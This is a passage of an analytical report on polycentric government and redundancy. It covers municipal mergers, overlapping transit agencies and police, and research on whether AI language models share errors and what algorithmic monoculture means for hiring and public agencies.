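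One reason is that merging two municipalities does not merge their schools. A school with 300 pupils needs the same teachers and heating whichever town hall pays for it. In economists' terms, the merger enlarged the firm (the municipality) but not its plants (the schools). This supports Ostrom and colleagues' distinction between providing a service and producing it.

Blom-Hansen, Houlberg and Serritzlew (2021) noted in *Jurisdiction Size and Local Government Effectiveness* that researchers knew almost nothing about how size affects the quality of local services, partly because quality is hard to measure. They measured it by grades on school exams, which external examiners help to mark. Grades rose after the reform by nearly the same amount in merged and unmerged municipalities.

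Mergers weakened local democracy, though the effects were mostly small, especially in the long run. People in merged municipalities became less confident that they could understand and take part in local politics, and other studies of the reform found lower turnout and less trust in local politicians.

Results from other countries are mixed. Blom-Hansen and colleagues cite a Dutch study that also found no effect on total spending, and reviews by Tavares (2018) and by Gendźwiłł, Kurniewicz and Swianiewicz (2021) in which some studies find savings and others do not. Blom-Hansen and colleagues suspect the findings vary because the best size for a municipality depends on the service, and municipalities in different countries provide different services. Merging municipalities might save money where they run sewers, for example, but not where they run schools.

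In the Danish reform, the government set the minimum size, but *Redrawing the map* notes that municipalities chose their own partners, so the results may not apply to mergers that a government forces on unwilling neighbors. The mergers also made municipalities larger without changing how much they overlapped, since each had its own territory both before and after. The studies therefore provide evidence on scale but very little on redundancy.

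### Water, green space and climate

In *The capacity of water governance to deal with the climate change adaptation challenge* (2014), Claudia Pahl-Wostl and Christian Knieper compared centralized, fragmented and polycentric systems of water management. They found that the polycentric systems were the best prepared for climate change.

Like McGinnis, however, they build part of the success into the definition, because they count a system as polycentric only if its authorities coordinate well. It would be more informative to know which conditions lead many authorities to coordinate, because a law can create ten water agencies but cannot make them cooperate.

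Climate policy is even harder to evaluate. Two cities can try different traffic rules and compare their air, but all countries share one atmosphere, so no researcher can observe the climate under polycentric and centralized government side by side. Researchers can compare how many cities adopt climate plans or how much each city reduces its own emissions. But if a factory moves from a strict city to a lax one, the strict city's record improves without any benefit to the climate.

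Other research examines single cases. *State-reinforced co-provision of community-governed greenspace in racially marginalized neighborhoods* (2025) examines NeighborSpace, a land trust that Chicago's mayor, the Park District and the Forest Preserve District created in 1996. The trust helps residents of neighborhoods with too few parks run their own green spaces. The study judges it a success and shows how several local governments can support a project that residents control. It has no comparison city, so it cannot show whether a single determined parks department would have done as well.

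### Rival transit agencies

Most of this evidence concerns service quality and cost, and little of it directly tests Landau's claim about reliability. For instance, a fire department that responds slowly on average could still protect a city when the neighboring department's trucks break down.

Surveys are unlikely to detect such benefits because serious failures are rare. Suppose that a police department has a 1% chance of collapsing in a crisis each year. If researchers follow 44 such departments for a year, there is a 64% chance that they will see no collapse (0.99^44). To distinguish reliably between annual risks of 1% and 2%, they would need about 2,300 years of data from each kind of department, for example 230 departments over ten years. They would also have to record whether another agency stepped in each time a department collapsed.

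The political scientist Jonathan Bendor came closer to testing Landau's theory in *Parallel Systems* (1985). He studied public transit in the San Francisco Bay Area, Minneapolis–St. Paul and Washington, D.C., which differed in how much their agencies overlapped.

The Bay Area had redundancy in the transit service itself. BART, the regional rail system, ran trains through a tube under the bay, and a separate agency, AC Transit, ran buses over the Bay Bridge. In January 1979 a train caught fire in the tube. The fire killed a firefighter and closed the tube to passengers for more than two months, but commuters could still take the bus. Ten years later, after Bendor's book had appeared, an earthquake closed the bridge for a month, but the trains kept crossing the bay. Neither service needed the other's route, and because the agencies had separate boards, BART could not cancel the competing buses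 to fill its trains.

In Minneapolis–St. Paul, the rivalry was over planning. The Metropolitan Transit Commission wanted to build a new system of vehicles on fixed tracks, while the Metropolitan Council, which planned for the whole region, preferred buses. Each had its own staff to argue its case to state legislators, so neither could easily hide the weaknesses of its plan. But a second planning body provides no backup service when the buses stop running. The rivalry may also have delayed decisions, which was good only if the rail plan was a mistake. The region did not open a light rail line until 2004.

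One transit authority ran both the buses and the trains in Washington. After the first subway line opened in 1976, the authority shortened many bus routes so that they carried passengers to stations instead of running alongside the trains. This saved money and made good use of an expensive subway, but it removed some of the service that passengers could have used when the trains failed. There was no independent bus agency with a reason to defend the parallel routes.

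Redundancy proved hard to sustain politically because it costs money every year but its benefits are visible only after a breakdown. A legislator who wants to end "duplication" can point to two half-empty vehicles on the same route, and an agency that defends them seems to be protecting its own jobs. Agencies may also prefer to divide the territory so that they don't have to compete. A redundant system may therefore disappear after a long, lucky period without breakdowns, when it seems least necessary.

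Bendor studied only three regions, and they differed in much besides redundancy, including their geography and what they had already built. His cases are most useful for showing how a backup helps and how a government comes to give it up. They cannot show how often backups prevent serious failures or whether backups are usually worth the cost.

### Coordination and unequal power

When there are many centers, they have to spend time dealing with each other. One of the 80 metropolitan areas had 91 police agencies, which makes 4,095 possible pairs. No department needs an agreement with all the others, and joint arrangements can cover many at once, but someone still has to negotiate them. McGinnis adds that citizens also have to put effort into organizing a community and finding the right office. He expects better services to make up for this in more cases than people might think. The police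 studies give him some support, though they measured police budgets and residents' experiences, not the hours residents and officials spent in meetings.

A more serious objection is that legally independent centers can have very unequal power. Tiffany Morrison and colleagues make this case in *The black box of power in polycentric environmental governance* (2019) and distinguish three kinds of power. Power by design comes from formal rules, such as control over a budget. Pragmatic power comes from people's freedom in how they carry out rules, and framing power comes from shaping how others understand a problem. A diagram of who may command whom leaves out most of this power.

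The villages near Chicago faced all three. Most federal grants for policing went to departments above a minimum budget, and Ostrom and Whitaker found that the villages were too small and too poor to qualify. The only such grant open to them in 1970 would have paid for a study of merging their police with their neighbors'. Nobody ordered the villages to merge, but the available funding favored merging. The villages also relied on a sheriff who served other towns and could decide whose case came first. National commissions had already described small departments as a problem to be solved.

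Having many governments does not guarantee that any of them will help a particular group. Chicago's racially marginalized neighborhoods lacked green space even though several governments were responsible for parks, according to the study of NeighborSpace. McGinnis thinks a truly polycentric system would give oppressed groups ways to escape rules imposed by others and to govern themselves. In practice, he expects existing inequalities to persist, and he warns that polycentric systems tend to change only in small steps, which makes it hard to correct a large injustice even when many people recognize it.

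Defenders can reply that the villagers were better off with weak governments of their own than with none. The villagers rated their police at least as highly as city residents rated a far richer department, and more of them thought local officials would listen. Merging with a larger city would have brought more money but less control over how officials spent it. This is a reason to keep the villages independent and change the grant rules, which Ostrom and Whitaker also wanted.

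Inequality between governing bodies also limits redundancy, because small ones often can't replace what large ones provide. The Cook County sheriff could send deputies and detectives to a village whose officers had all quit. If the sheriff's laboratory had closed, a village with six full-time officers could not have replaced it.

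## Do different AI systems make the same mistakes?

Ten cities that consult AI can still make up for each other's failures if their AI systems make different mistakes. How likely this is depends on whether the cities all use copies of one model, different models from one supplier, or models from different suppliers.

Most research on this question concerns large language models, AI systems that learn patterns from huge amounts of text and use them to write new text. Copies of the same model are the most likely to get the same questions wrong. Models from different suppliers do so less often, but still much more often than they would if their errors were independent. Researchers disagree about how much of this overlap comes from the models and how much from the questions.

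### Copies of one model

A language model picks its words partly at random, so two copies may answer the same question differently. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested whether this randomness makes a group of copies better than a single one. They set up small prediction markets, where traders buy shares in the answer they expect to be right and the price combines their judgments. The traders were ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The questions came from a test about popular misconceptions, and each offered one true and one false answer.

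The errors of any two honest traders, meaning copies not instructed to mislead, had a correlation of about 0.70. Ten such traders carry as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters, by the formula for the effective number. Ten-trader markets were right 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, a gap within the margin of error. Markets with up to 40 copies were also no more accurate than a single copy. The traders could see the current price, which may have raised the correlation, but the errors of copies of the same model that answered alone still had a correlation of 0.59.

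Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, explain why more copies help so little. They gave 15 open models 529 problems about quantities that people can only estimate, such as how much coffee a conference drinks. Each model answered each problem about 350 times, which let the researchers split every error into two parts:

error of one answer = model's average error on that problem + random deviation

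The random deviations of different copies were unrelated, so averaging many answers canceled them out. Averaging did not remove the model's average error, because every copy shared it. In the median model, this shared error accounted for about 91% of the variation in errors, and averaging 30 copies reduced the error by only 1.7%. If a model's typical answer is ten times too high, the average of 30 answers will also be about ten times too high.

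When five copies of the same AI revised their answers after reading one another's, the spread among the answers fell by 93%, but they were hardly any closer to the truth. Agreement among copies after a discussion is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to preference training, in which developers show a model pairs of answers and train it to favor the preferred one. The researchers compared versions of Tulu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, before and after this training. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. In a different model, it rose from 0.18 to 0.64, but before preference training that model was right only 54% of the time when choosing between two answers, so its copies were close to guessing.

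Low correlation between copies' errors is useful only if the individual answers remain good. Copies that guess at random have uncorrelated errors, but their advice is useless. The researchers saw a similar problem when they raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more random. Going from 0.3 to 1.0 cut the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 with little loss of accuracy. At 1.5 the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy also fell, from 71% to 62%.

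This also makes the effect of preference training harder to judge. The larger Tulu model's accuracy rose from 68% to 78% as its copies became more alike, so a government would probably still prefer the trained version. These experiments compared only copies of one model, so they do not establish that preference training leads models from different suppliers to make the same mistakes.

### Different models

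Adding a different model usually contributes more independent information than adding another copy of the same one. Begin and colleagues compared four small models from four developers and found an average error correlation of 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.40 between different models. Ten forecasters count as about 1.4 independent ones when the correlation is 0.68, and about 2.2 when it is 0.40.

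*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied over 350 models, most of them on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both chose the same wrong answer, using only questions that both got wrong, so that two good models wouldn't look alike just because both are usually right.

When two models on Helm, a Stanford University leaderboard of 71 models, both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so random picks among them would match a third of the time. On a leaderboard from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, the rate was 42%. Most of those questions had nine wrong answers, so random picks would match only 12.7% of the time.

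Kim and colleagues found that models were slightly more likely to agree if they shared a supplier. After allowing for the models' accuracy and other features, a shared supplier raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. A shared base architecture raised it by 7.6 points on Hugging Face, where that information was available. In a smaller test, 20 models rated how well résumés fit job descriptions, and the effect of a shared supplier was too small to distinguish from chance.

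Accuracy mattered more on Helm. The estimates imply that when two models from different companies are both wrong, and each is one standard deviation more accurate than average, they would choose the same wrong answer about 74% of the time. Cities that each buy a leading model from a different company may get less variety than they expect. Accurate models make fewer errors, however, so the higher rate applies to fewer questions.

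Buying models from different suppliers also doesn't guarantee that they will make different mistakes. When a Google model and one from a company called Writer were both wrong on Helm, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. A city that used one as a backup for the other would have paid for two models that made nearly the same mistakes.

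Such overlap also weakens AI as a check on other AI. When Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models, the graders marked wrong answers as right if they had made the same mistakes. The graders therefore tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from their own supplier.

Fortuna and Bertalanič found that shared origin had almost no effect. The average errors of two models had a correlation of 0.83 whether or not the models came from the same family. One reason is that all 15 models erred toward the middle, guessing too high when the true number was small and too low when it was very large. Their errors still differed somewhat, and mixing five models of similar accuracy gave 6.6% less error than using the same models in separate teams.

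However, none of the 4,928 mixtures of models tested was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. This result supports using a single supplier when an agency wants one good estimate. It is a weaker argument for giving ten cities the same model because, as with Ostrom's fisheries, they also want to avoid all failing at once.

### Forecasts about the same event

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which would make the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Some models' training data may have included the outcomes, but the correlation was 0.78 after Spiro removed the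 questions where this seemed likely.

The number does not fully support that description because of how Spiro calculated errors. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Every forecaster's error on a question includes the same outcome, so a surprising outcome shifts all the errors in the same direction.

Suppose that half the events happen, and that two forecasters know nothing about them. Each picks probabilities that vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points, without consulting the other. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each forecast a variance of 0.04, so the correlation between their errors is:

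0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) ≈ 0.86

Their forecasts have nothing in common, yet their errors are more highly correlated than those of the three AI models. Spiro also notes that human forecasters' errors typically correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3. But that range comes from earlier research rather than from the same 568 questions, and the comparison is fair only if the outcomes were about equally unpredictable in both.

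The direction of the errors in Spiro is better evidence of a shared tendency. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average, so consulting all three would not remove that bias.

### Allowing for difficult questions

Shared outcomes can make errors coincide even when the models don't resemble each other. So can questions that are hard for almost anyone, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that such questions could explain much of the agreement that earlier studies found. "Monoculture" here is short for algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision makers rely on the same algorithm or on algorithms that err alike. Nikhil Garg also coauthored the study by Kim and colleagues.

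Whether two models agree too often depends on how much agreement to expect from independent ones. If the models are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the simplest answer is:

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both are wrong. Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly and are both right or both wrong on 68. The formula predicts agreement on only 58 (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58), so the models seem to agree on ten questions too many.

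Now suppose that 50 of the questions are easy and 50 are hard:

| Questions | Accuracy of each model | Expected agreement if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 50 easy | 90% | 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, or 41 questions |
| 50 hard | 50% | 0.5² + 0.5² = 50%, or 25 questions |
| All 100 | 70% | 66 questions |

After allowing for difficulty, two independent models would already agree on 66 questions. The models' answers are the same as before, but against this higher baseline their excess agreement falls from ten questions to two. The correlation between their errors also falls, from 0.24 to about 0.06.

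Jo and colleagues made this kind of adjustment with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates an ability for each test taker and a difficulty for each question. They estimated a separate difficulty for every answer option, so a tempting wrong answer counted as hard for all models. In data from the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, the adjustment made the correlations much smaller, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

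But the adjustment can also hide similarity, because the researchers have to estimate difficulty from the models' answers. If every model learned the same false claim from the internet, they would all get a question about it wrong. The method would classify that question as hard, even if a local engineer could easily answer it.

Jo and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 40 random forests, a type of statistical prediction program, trained to predict whether a person earns over $50,000. When compared only with one another, the programs did not appear correlated, even though they all worked in much the same way. The correlation appeared only after the researchers added other types of programs, which correctly predicted some cases that the random forests got wrong. OpenAI's models on Helm also seemed unrelated until the comparison included other companies' models. Similarity is therefore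 hardest to detect when all the available models are alike.

The paper also proves that a flexible enough account of hidden factors can explain away any pattern of agreement. Statistics alone cannot determine how much agreement is too much, so researchers have to decide which shared causes to treat as normal. The paper recommends stating that choice openly and checking whether the result holds under other reasonable choices.

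By this standard, the Helm results are inconclusive. Its models may be independent once difficulty is accounted for, or so similar that the method can't detect it. The evidence from Hugging Face is clearer. Models there fell into two clusters that matched their developers and model families rather than their accuracy or the subjects they were good at. Jo and colleagues concluded that some monoculture exists there.

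The number of shared failures matters for redundancy, whatever their cause. If the models in two agencies both miss a flood, residents are in the same danger whether or not the flood was hard to predict. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy. If a question is hard for both people and machines, switching suppliers will not help, but AI has not made matters worse either. If it is hard only for language models, a human expert or a different kind of program could catch the error. Distinguishing these cases requires testing people on the same questions, which the leaderboards do not do.

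### Newer models

Several studies from 2026 cover newer models or account for question difficulty in other ways. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6 and a version of Grok, on ten sets of questions. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how likely models were to choose each wrong answer. They then calculated how much more often the pair failed together than expected by chance, as a share of the largest possible excess.

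They also measured how differently the models write. They compared the models' answers to unrelated open-ended prompts using a file-compression program, which shrinks two texts more when they contain similar patterns. The excess was 17% for the pairs of models that wrote most alike and 9% for those that wrote least alike. The link was modest but had the same direction on all ten sets of questions. Similarity in the meaning of two models' answers was a poor predictor of whether they would fail together.

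Even the least similar pairs of models failed together more often than the baseline predicted. The baseline accounts for tempting wrong answers, but it uses each model's overall error rate even for hard questions. Some of the extra shared failures could therefore be due to question difficulty.

*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help* (2026) tested models on a narrow statistical task, estimating how strongly each of several variables predicts an outcome. The errors of two Google Gemini 3 models had a correlation of 0.99 with each other and 0.96 or 0.97 with those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, so changing supplier made almost no difference. These figures rest on only 34 estimates, and part of the overlap came from one shared mistake, confusing a variable's overall relationship to the outcome with its effect when the other variables stay the same.

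Programs written by different models also fail together, which matters for the revival of N-version programming. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A majority vote among five of them gained less than half the reliability that independent programs would have provided. Voting still helped, as it did in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

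### From benchmarks to government decisions

None of these studies measured decisions by real governments. Benchmark questions have known answers, while a city choosing between a road and a clinic may never learn which choice was better. Multiple-choice tests also offer only a few wrong answers, so two models that would make different mistakes in a written report may choose the same wrong option.

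The multiple-choice format can itself create patterns in errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, studied 24 models and found that the largest pattern in their errors, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali moved the answers to different letters, the pattern followed the letters. It came mainly from one very small model, so it does not explain the overlap in the other studies. This pattern also can't arise in a policy memo, which has no answer letters.

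Benchmarks may also overstate how alike two users of one model will be, because researchers usually give every copy the same instructions, while real users give different ones. Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of a model different roles, such as skeptic or subject expert, and the correlation between their errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. Mixing models from two developers lowered it only slightly further, to 0.40. Ali found that one model's errors on different questions tended to be correlated when the questions shared worked examples in the prompt, but not when the answers were drawn independently. Cities that copy their instructions from one vendor may therefore share mistakes that the model alone would not have caused.

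Varying how a model approaches a task has a smaller effect. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), researchers had models translate programming tasks into precise logical statements, either twice in one formal language or once in each of two. Using two languages lowered the rate of identical errors from 25.2% to 21.9% on one set of tasks and from 10.1% to 5.7% on another, so most of these errors remained.

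How much users leave to the model also matters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) reports that AI coding assistants have standardized programmers' style but left their broader approaches to problems diverse. For instance, more programmers now use 42 as the starting value for random numbers, an arbitrary choice they tend to leave to the assistant. The paper suggests that people's work becomes alike in the parts they delegate but not in the parts they specify. By the same logic, two cities that ask a model to draft a housing policy from scratch would probably get more similar results than two that give it their own detailed plans.

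Local data could make cities' errors differ even more. If a city gives a model its own inspection records, that model has facts that another city's copy lacks, which is closer to the functional diversity that engineers recommend. But errors can become more similar if every city buys the same flood map or connects its model to the same search engine. Tieman and Markou argue that researchers should compare complete systems, including their instructions, memory and tools, though their own study compared only the models.

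## What happens when many decision makers use one model?

A shared error does harm only when people act on it, so test scores alone cannot show how a common model would affect many decision centers. Researchers have studied this mostly in hiring, where many employers judge the same applicants and someone rejected by one can try the next. The literature began with Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), which proved that when employers can all buy the same ranking of candidates, each may gain by switching to a more accurate shared ranking whatever the others do, yet all of them may end up with worse hires than before.

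### Two employers and three candidates

In the model, two employers each hire one person from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with an algorithm that a vendor sells to both. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator. The two evaluators err independently, but employers who both use the algorithm get the same ranking. The employers hire in random order, and each takes the highest candidate in its ranking who is still available.

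Suppose the candidates are Ann, Ben and Cara, who are worth 10, 5 and 0 to any employer. One standard way to describe imperfect rankings, the Mallows model, makes a ranking φ times less likely for every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. If φ is 2, a ranking with one pair reversed is half as likely as the correct ranking, and one with two pairs reversed is a quarter as likely. A higher φ therefore means more accuracy. Let φ be 2 for the evaluators and 2.2 for the algorithm. The table gives the average value of the person one employer hires:

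| This employer uses | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluator | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| The algorithm | 6.41 | 6.19 |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both employers adopt it. Each then averages 6.19, less than the 6.21 it would average if both kept their own evaluators.

Ann's chances explain why. The algorithm ranks her first 60.2% of the time, and an evaluator does so only 57.1% of the time. But two employers who both use the algorithm's ranking hire its top two candidates, so Ann goes unhired whenever it ranks her last, which happens 12.4% of the time. If the employers use separate evaluators, one can misjudge Ann badly and the other may still hire her, so she goes unhired only 11.6% of the time.

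Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everyone down because each driver has a good reason to use it. Their theorem is much more general than this example. It shows that, however accurate the human evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both employers will adopt even though it leaves them jointly worse off, provided two conditions hold. One is that when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate in either ranking is better on average than that ranking's runner-up. The other is that the employer who hires second does better when the first employer uses a less accurate ranking. The Mallows model always meets both conditions.

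This does not hold for all models of ranking. In the well-known Plackett–Luce model, sharing a ranking makes no difference. Kleinberg and Raghavan also found cases where an employer does better with its rival's algorithm than with an equally accurate evaluator of its own.

The losses can also be small. In the example each employer loses about 0.2%, and in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples the loss is about 4%. A slightly better algorithm would remove the 0.2% loss. If φ were 2.3 instead of 2.2, each employer would average 6.25, and sharing would be better.

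Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that employers who each pick the advice that suits them best still get at least half the total value that the best combination of choices would bring. This holds for any number of employers and sources of advice, if no hire has negative value and each ranking is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. The guarantee weakens as advice becomes systematically biased, and with enough bias it disappears. A government could therefore rely on it only if it already knew that the shared model was not badly biased, which is often disputed.

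### From rivals to agencies that check each other

The theorem carries over most directly to public bodies that choose from the same pool. Two research funders may receive proposals from the same scientists, and a good project that one overlooks can still get money from the other. If both use the same model to rank proposals, a good project that the model ranks too low gets no money from either.

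Agencies that check each other differ from rivals because they examine the same case and neither takes an option away from the other. Suppose two agencies inspect every bridge in a county, each misses one dangerous crack in ten, and a warning from either closes the bridge. If their errors are independent, they both miss 1% of the cracks. If they share a model, they both miss whatever it misses, so the model has to miss fewer than 1% to be an improvement. That is less than a tenth of each agency's own miss rate, whereas the hiring algorithm only had to be slightly better than the evaluators. Independence therefore matters much more between checkers than the theorem about rivals suggests.

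The conflict between individual and joint interests does carry over. Say the available model misses 5% of the cracks. If one agency adopts it, the two together miss only 0.5%. If the second agency follows, its own miss rate falls from 10% to 5%, which will look like progress to that agency. But the share of cracks that both agencies miss rises from 0.5% to 5%.

### Rejected everywhere

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the main field evidence. It uses records from December 2018 to December 2022 from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for 156 employers. The records cover about 3.4 million applicants, 4.2 million applications and 1,746 positions.

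Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, trust and planning ability. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the play of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. The model then marked each applicant "recommended" or "not recommended". On average, 41.8% of applications were marked "not recommended", and a human was unlikely to look at these because a typical position drew about 2,400 applications. Bommasani and colleagues treat "not recommended" as a rejection, though they could not observe employers' final decisions.

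Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected from all of them, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten. The first figure represents roughly 3,600 people, but the second represents only about 20, because just 522 people made exactly ten applications.

These rates are higher than independent decisions would produce. If every position independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four (0.418⁴), and about 0.02% of those who applied to ten would be rejected from all ten. Positions differ in how selective they are, so Bommasani and colleagues calculated a more careful baseline from each position's own rejection rate. For every number of applications they examined, more people were rejected everywhere than this baseline predicted, and the difference was far larger than chance could explain.

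They then applied the same test to an earlier experiment by Patrick Kline and colleagues, who had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Some of those companies probably used screening algorithms, but nothing suggests that they shared a vendor. Across all numbers of applications, the baseline's predictions differed from the results by no more than chance would produce. It predicted that 33.3% of applicants with four applications would hear from nobody, and 28.9% did. For applicants with 15 applications, it predicted 1.6%, and the actual figure was 1.9%.

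### Weak applicants or a shared vendor?

Part of the contrast between the two datasets may have a simpler explanation than shared algorithms. Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be about equally appealing. Real applicants vary more, and a weak one may be rejected everywhere even if every employer judges independently and well. Eckhardt and Lee made the same point about hard inputs.

A hypothetical example shows how much this explanation could account for. Suppose every employer decides separately, but one applicant in five is weak and has an 85% chance of rejection each time, while the others have a 31% chance. The average rejection rate is then 41.8%, as in the pymetrics data. About 11% of people applying to four positions would be rejected from all of them, as would about 4% of those applying to ten. These rates are close to what Bommasani and colleagues found with a single vendor.

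They had no outside measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted success at work, so they cannot rule this out. Agreement among human managers could have a similar effect. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, acknowledges that hiring managers often agreed about whom to interview before algorithms screened applicants.

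Other details of the study point to the vendor as a cause. Forty-two models were used for positions at more than one company. More importantly, pymetrics stored each person's results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days. Someone who played the games badly once was judged on that performance by every employer they applied to through pymetrics for most of a year. Interviews with a different manager at each company would at least have let them try again on another day.

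Bommasani and colleagues also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models to simulate applying everywhere. Fifty-two models recommended even the least successful applicant, so the models did differ, and everyone was suitable for some positions by pymetrics' own standards. When the simulated applicants applied only to positions linked to their actual choices, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the outcomes had been independent. Some of that gap may again reflect real differences between people. A better test would follow the same applicants through a group of employers using one vendor and a group using several, then measure how the people hired performed.

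Raghavan has since become less worried about monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that a shared algorithm does not leave more people without work. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten end up without one however employers rank them. An employer whose first choice is taken moves down the list, so rejection by one company does not mean rejection by all. A shared algorithm changes which ten people go without a job, and Hedden and Raghavan find no general reason to expect it to be worse for any particular group.

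This reply works well for jobs, but many government decisions have no fixed number of places. Suppose three programs can each help a disabled person, and each wrongly rejects one eligible applicant in ten. If they decide independently, all three will reject one eligible person in 1,000. If they share a model with the same error rate, all three will reject one in ten. Hedden and Raghavan accept that separate algorithms with a fixed passing score would let more people through, but answer that this amounts to assuming more jobs. For benefits, a legislature may want more eligible people to get through. Separate algorithms would also let more ineligible people through, because they too get three chances.

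### Do people take on a model's errors?

Agencies that consult one model could stay independent if their staff noticed its mistakes. Spiro, who compared the AI forecasts discussed earlier, also tested whether the models' errors had spread to human forecasters on Metaculus. The test used 179 questions open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the community's forecast from before November with its forecast from February 2023 or soon after, to see whether it had moved toward the AI models' predictions.

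The community's forecast had moved slightly toward the models'. But forecasts usually move toward the truth as news comes in, and the models' answers also tended to point toward the truth. After Spiro allowed for this, the remaining shift was small and could easily have been chance. When the models' forecast was ten percentage points above the community's, the community's forecast rose by about 0.2 points more than the outcome alone would explain. The data are compatible with anything from 0.3 points away from the models to 0.7 points toward them.

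Spiro does not treat this as proof that people resist AI errors. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it found. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled and much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to AI. The site reports a median, which might not shift if only a minority of people copied an AI. The AI forecasts came from models released after early 2023, so they are only a stand-in for the advice people could have received at the time.

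A second result from Spiro may matter more. Before ChatGPT existed, the human forecasters overestimated some topics more than others, in much the same pattern as the models (a correlation of 0.87). Afterwards the resemblance disappeared. With only five topics, both results could be due to chance, but Spiro's explanation that the models learned human biases from human writing is plausible. If so, an official who has never used AI may still be a poor check on it, because both have the same biases.

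Less expert people seem to defer much more. *The Flattening* (Hatmi, 2026), a student essay on business risk, cites a preprint study of 1,372 people in which 79.8% followed AI recommendations even when these were wrong. Correct advice raised their accuracy by 25 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 14, but their confidence rose either way. The essay also cites an experiment with 758 management consultants. AI improved the quality of their work by 40% on tasks it handled well, but the consultants who used it did 19 percentage points worse on a task beyond its abilities.

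Decision makers who share a model can make the same mistakes even if they don't always follow its advice. Suppose two officials in different cities consult a model that is wrong 5% of the time, and each follows wrong advice 80% of the time. Ignoring any other mistakes, each official is wrong in 4% of cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.16% of cases. But both get bad advice in the same cases, so both are wrong in 3.2% of cases (0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8), which is 20 times as often.

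### Better ideas that are more alike

Shared AI could also narrow the range of policies that cities try. Experiments on creative work suggest that AI improves what each person produces but makes the results more similar. In a product-design experiment that Hatmi describes, nine participants who used ChatGPT to help invent a toy all gave it the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Only 6% of the ideas produced with AI were distinct, while everyone who worked without it came up with a unique concept.

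Hatmi also reports a preprint meta-analysis of 379 experimental conditions. AI raised the quality of individual work by 0.27 standard deviations and lowered the diversity of the work as a group by 0.86. Hatmi sums this up as a ratio of three to one, but the two numbers measure different things, so the ratio doesn't show that the lost variety matters three times as much as the gain in quality. The experiments also used creative tasks, and nobody seems to have measured whether city governments that use AI propose more similar policies.

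Whether the trade is a good one depends on what happens after the first attempt. Imagine that ten cities each try a policy against homelessness and that all of them then copy the one that worked best. What counts in the long run is the best result of the ten, not the average. If results follow a bell curve, the best of ten independent attempts lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If AI raises every city's expected result by 0.27 but makes the results go together with correlation ρ, the best of ten becomes:

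best result = 0.27 + 1.54 × √(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.5 this is 1.36, so the typical city does better at first, but the policy they all end up copying is worse. The two effects balance at a correlation of about 0.32. With only three cities, the break-even correlation rises to about 0.54 because they have less variety to lose. Parallel experiments are therefore most vulnerable to a shared model when many centers run them, which is when supporters of polycentric government expect to learn the most.

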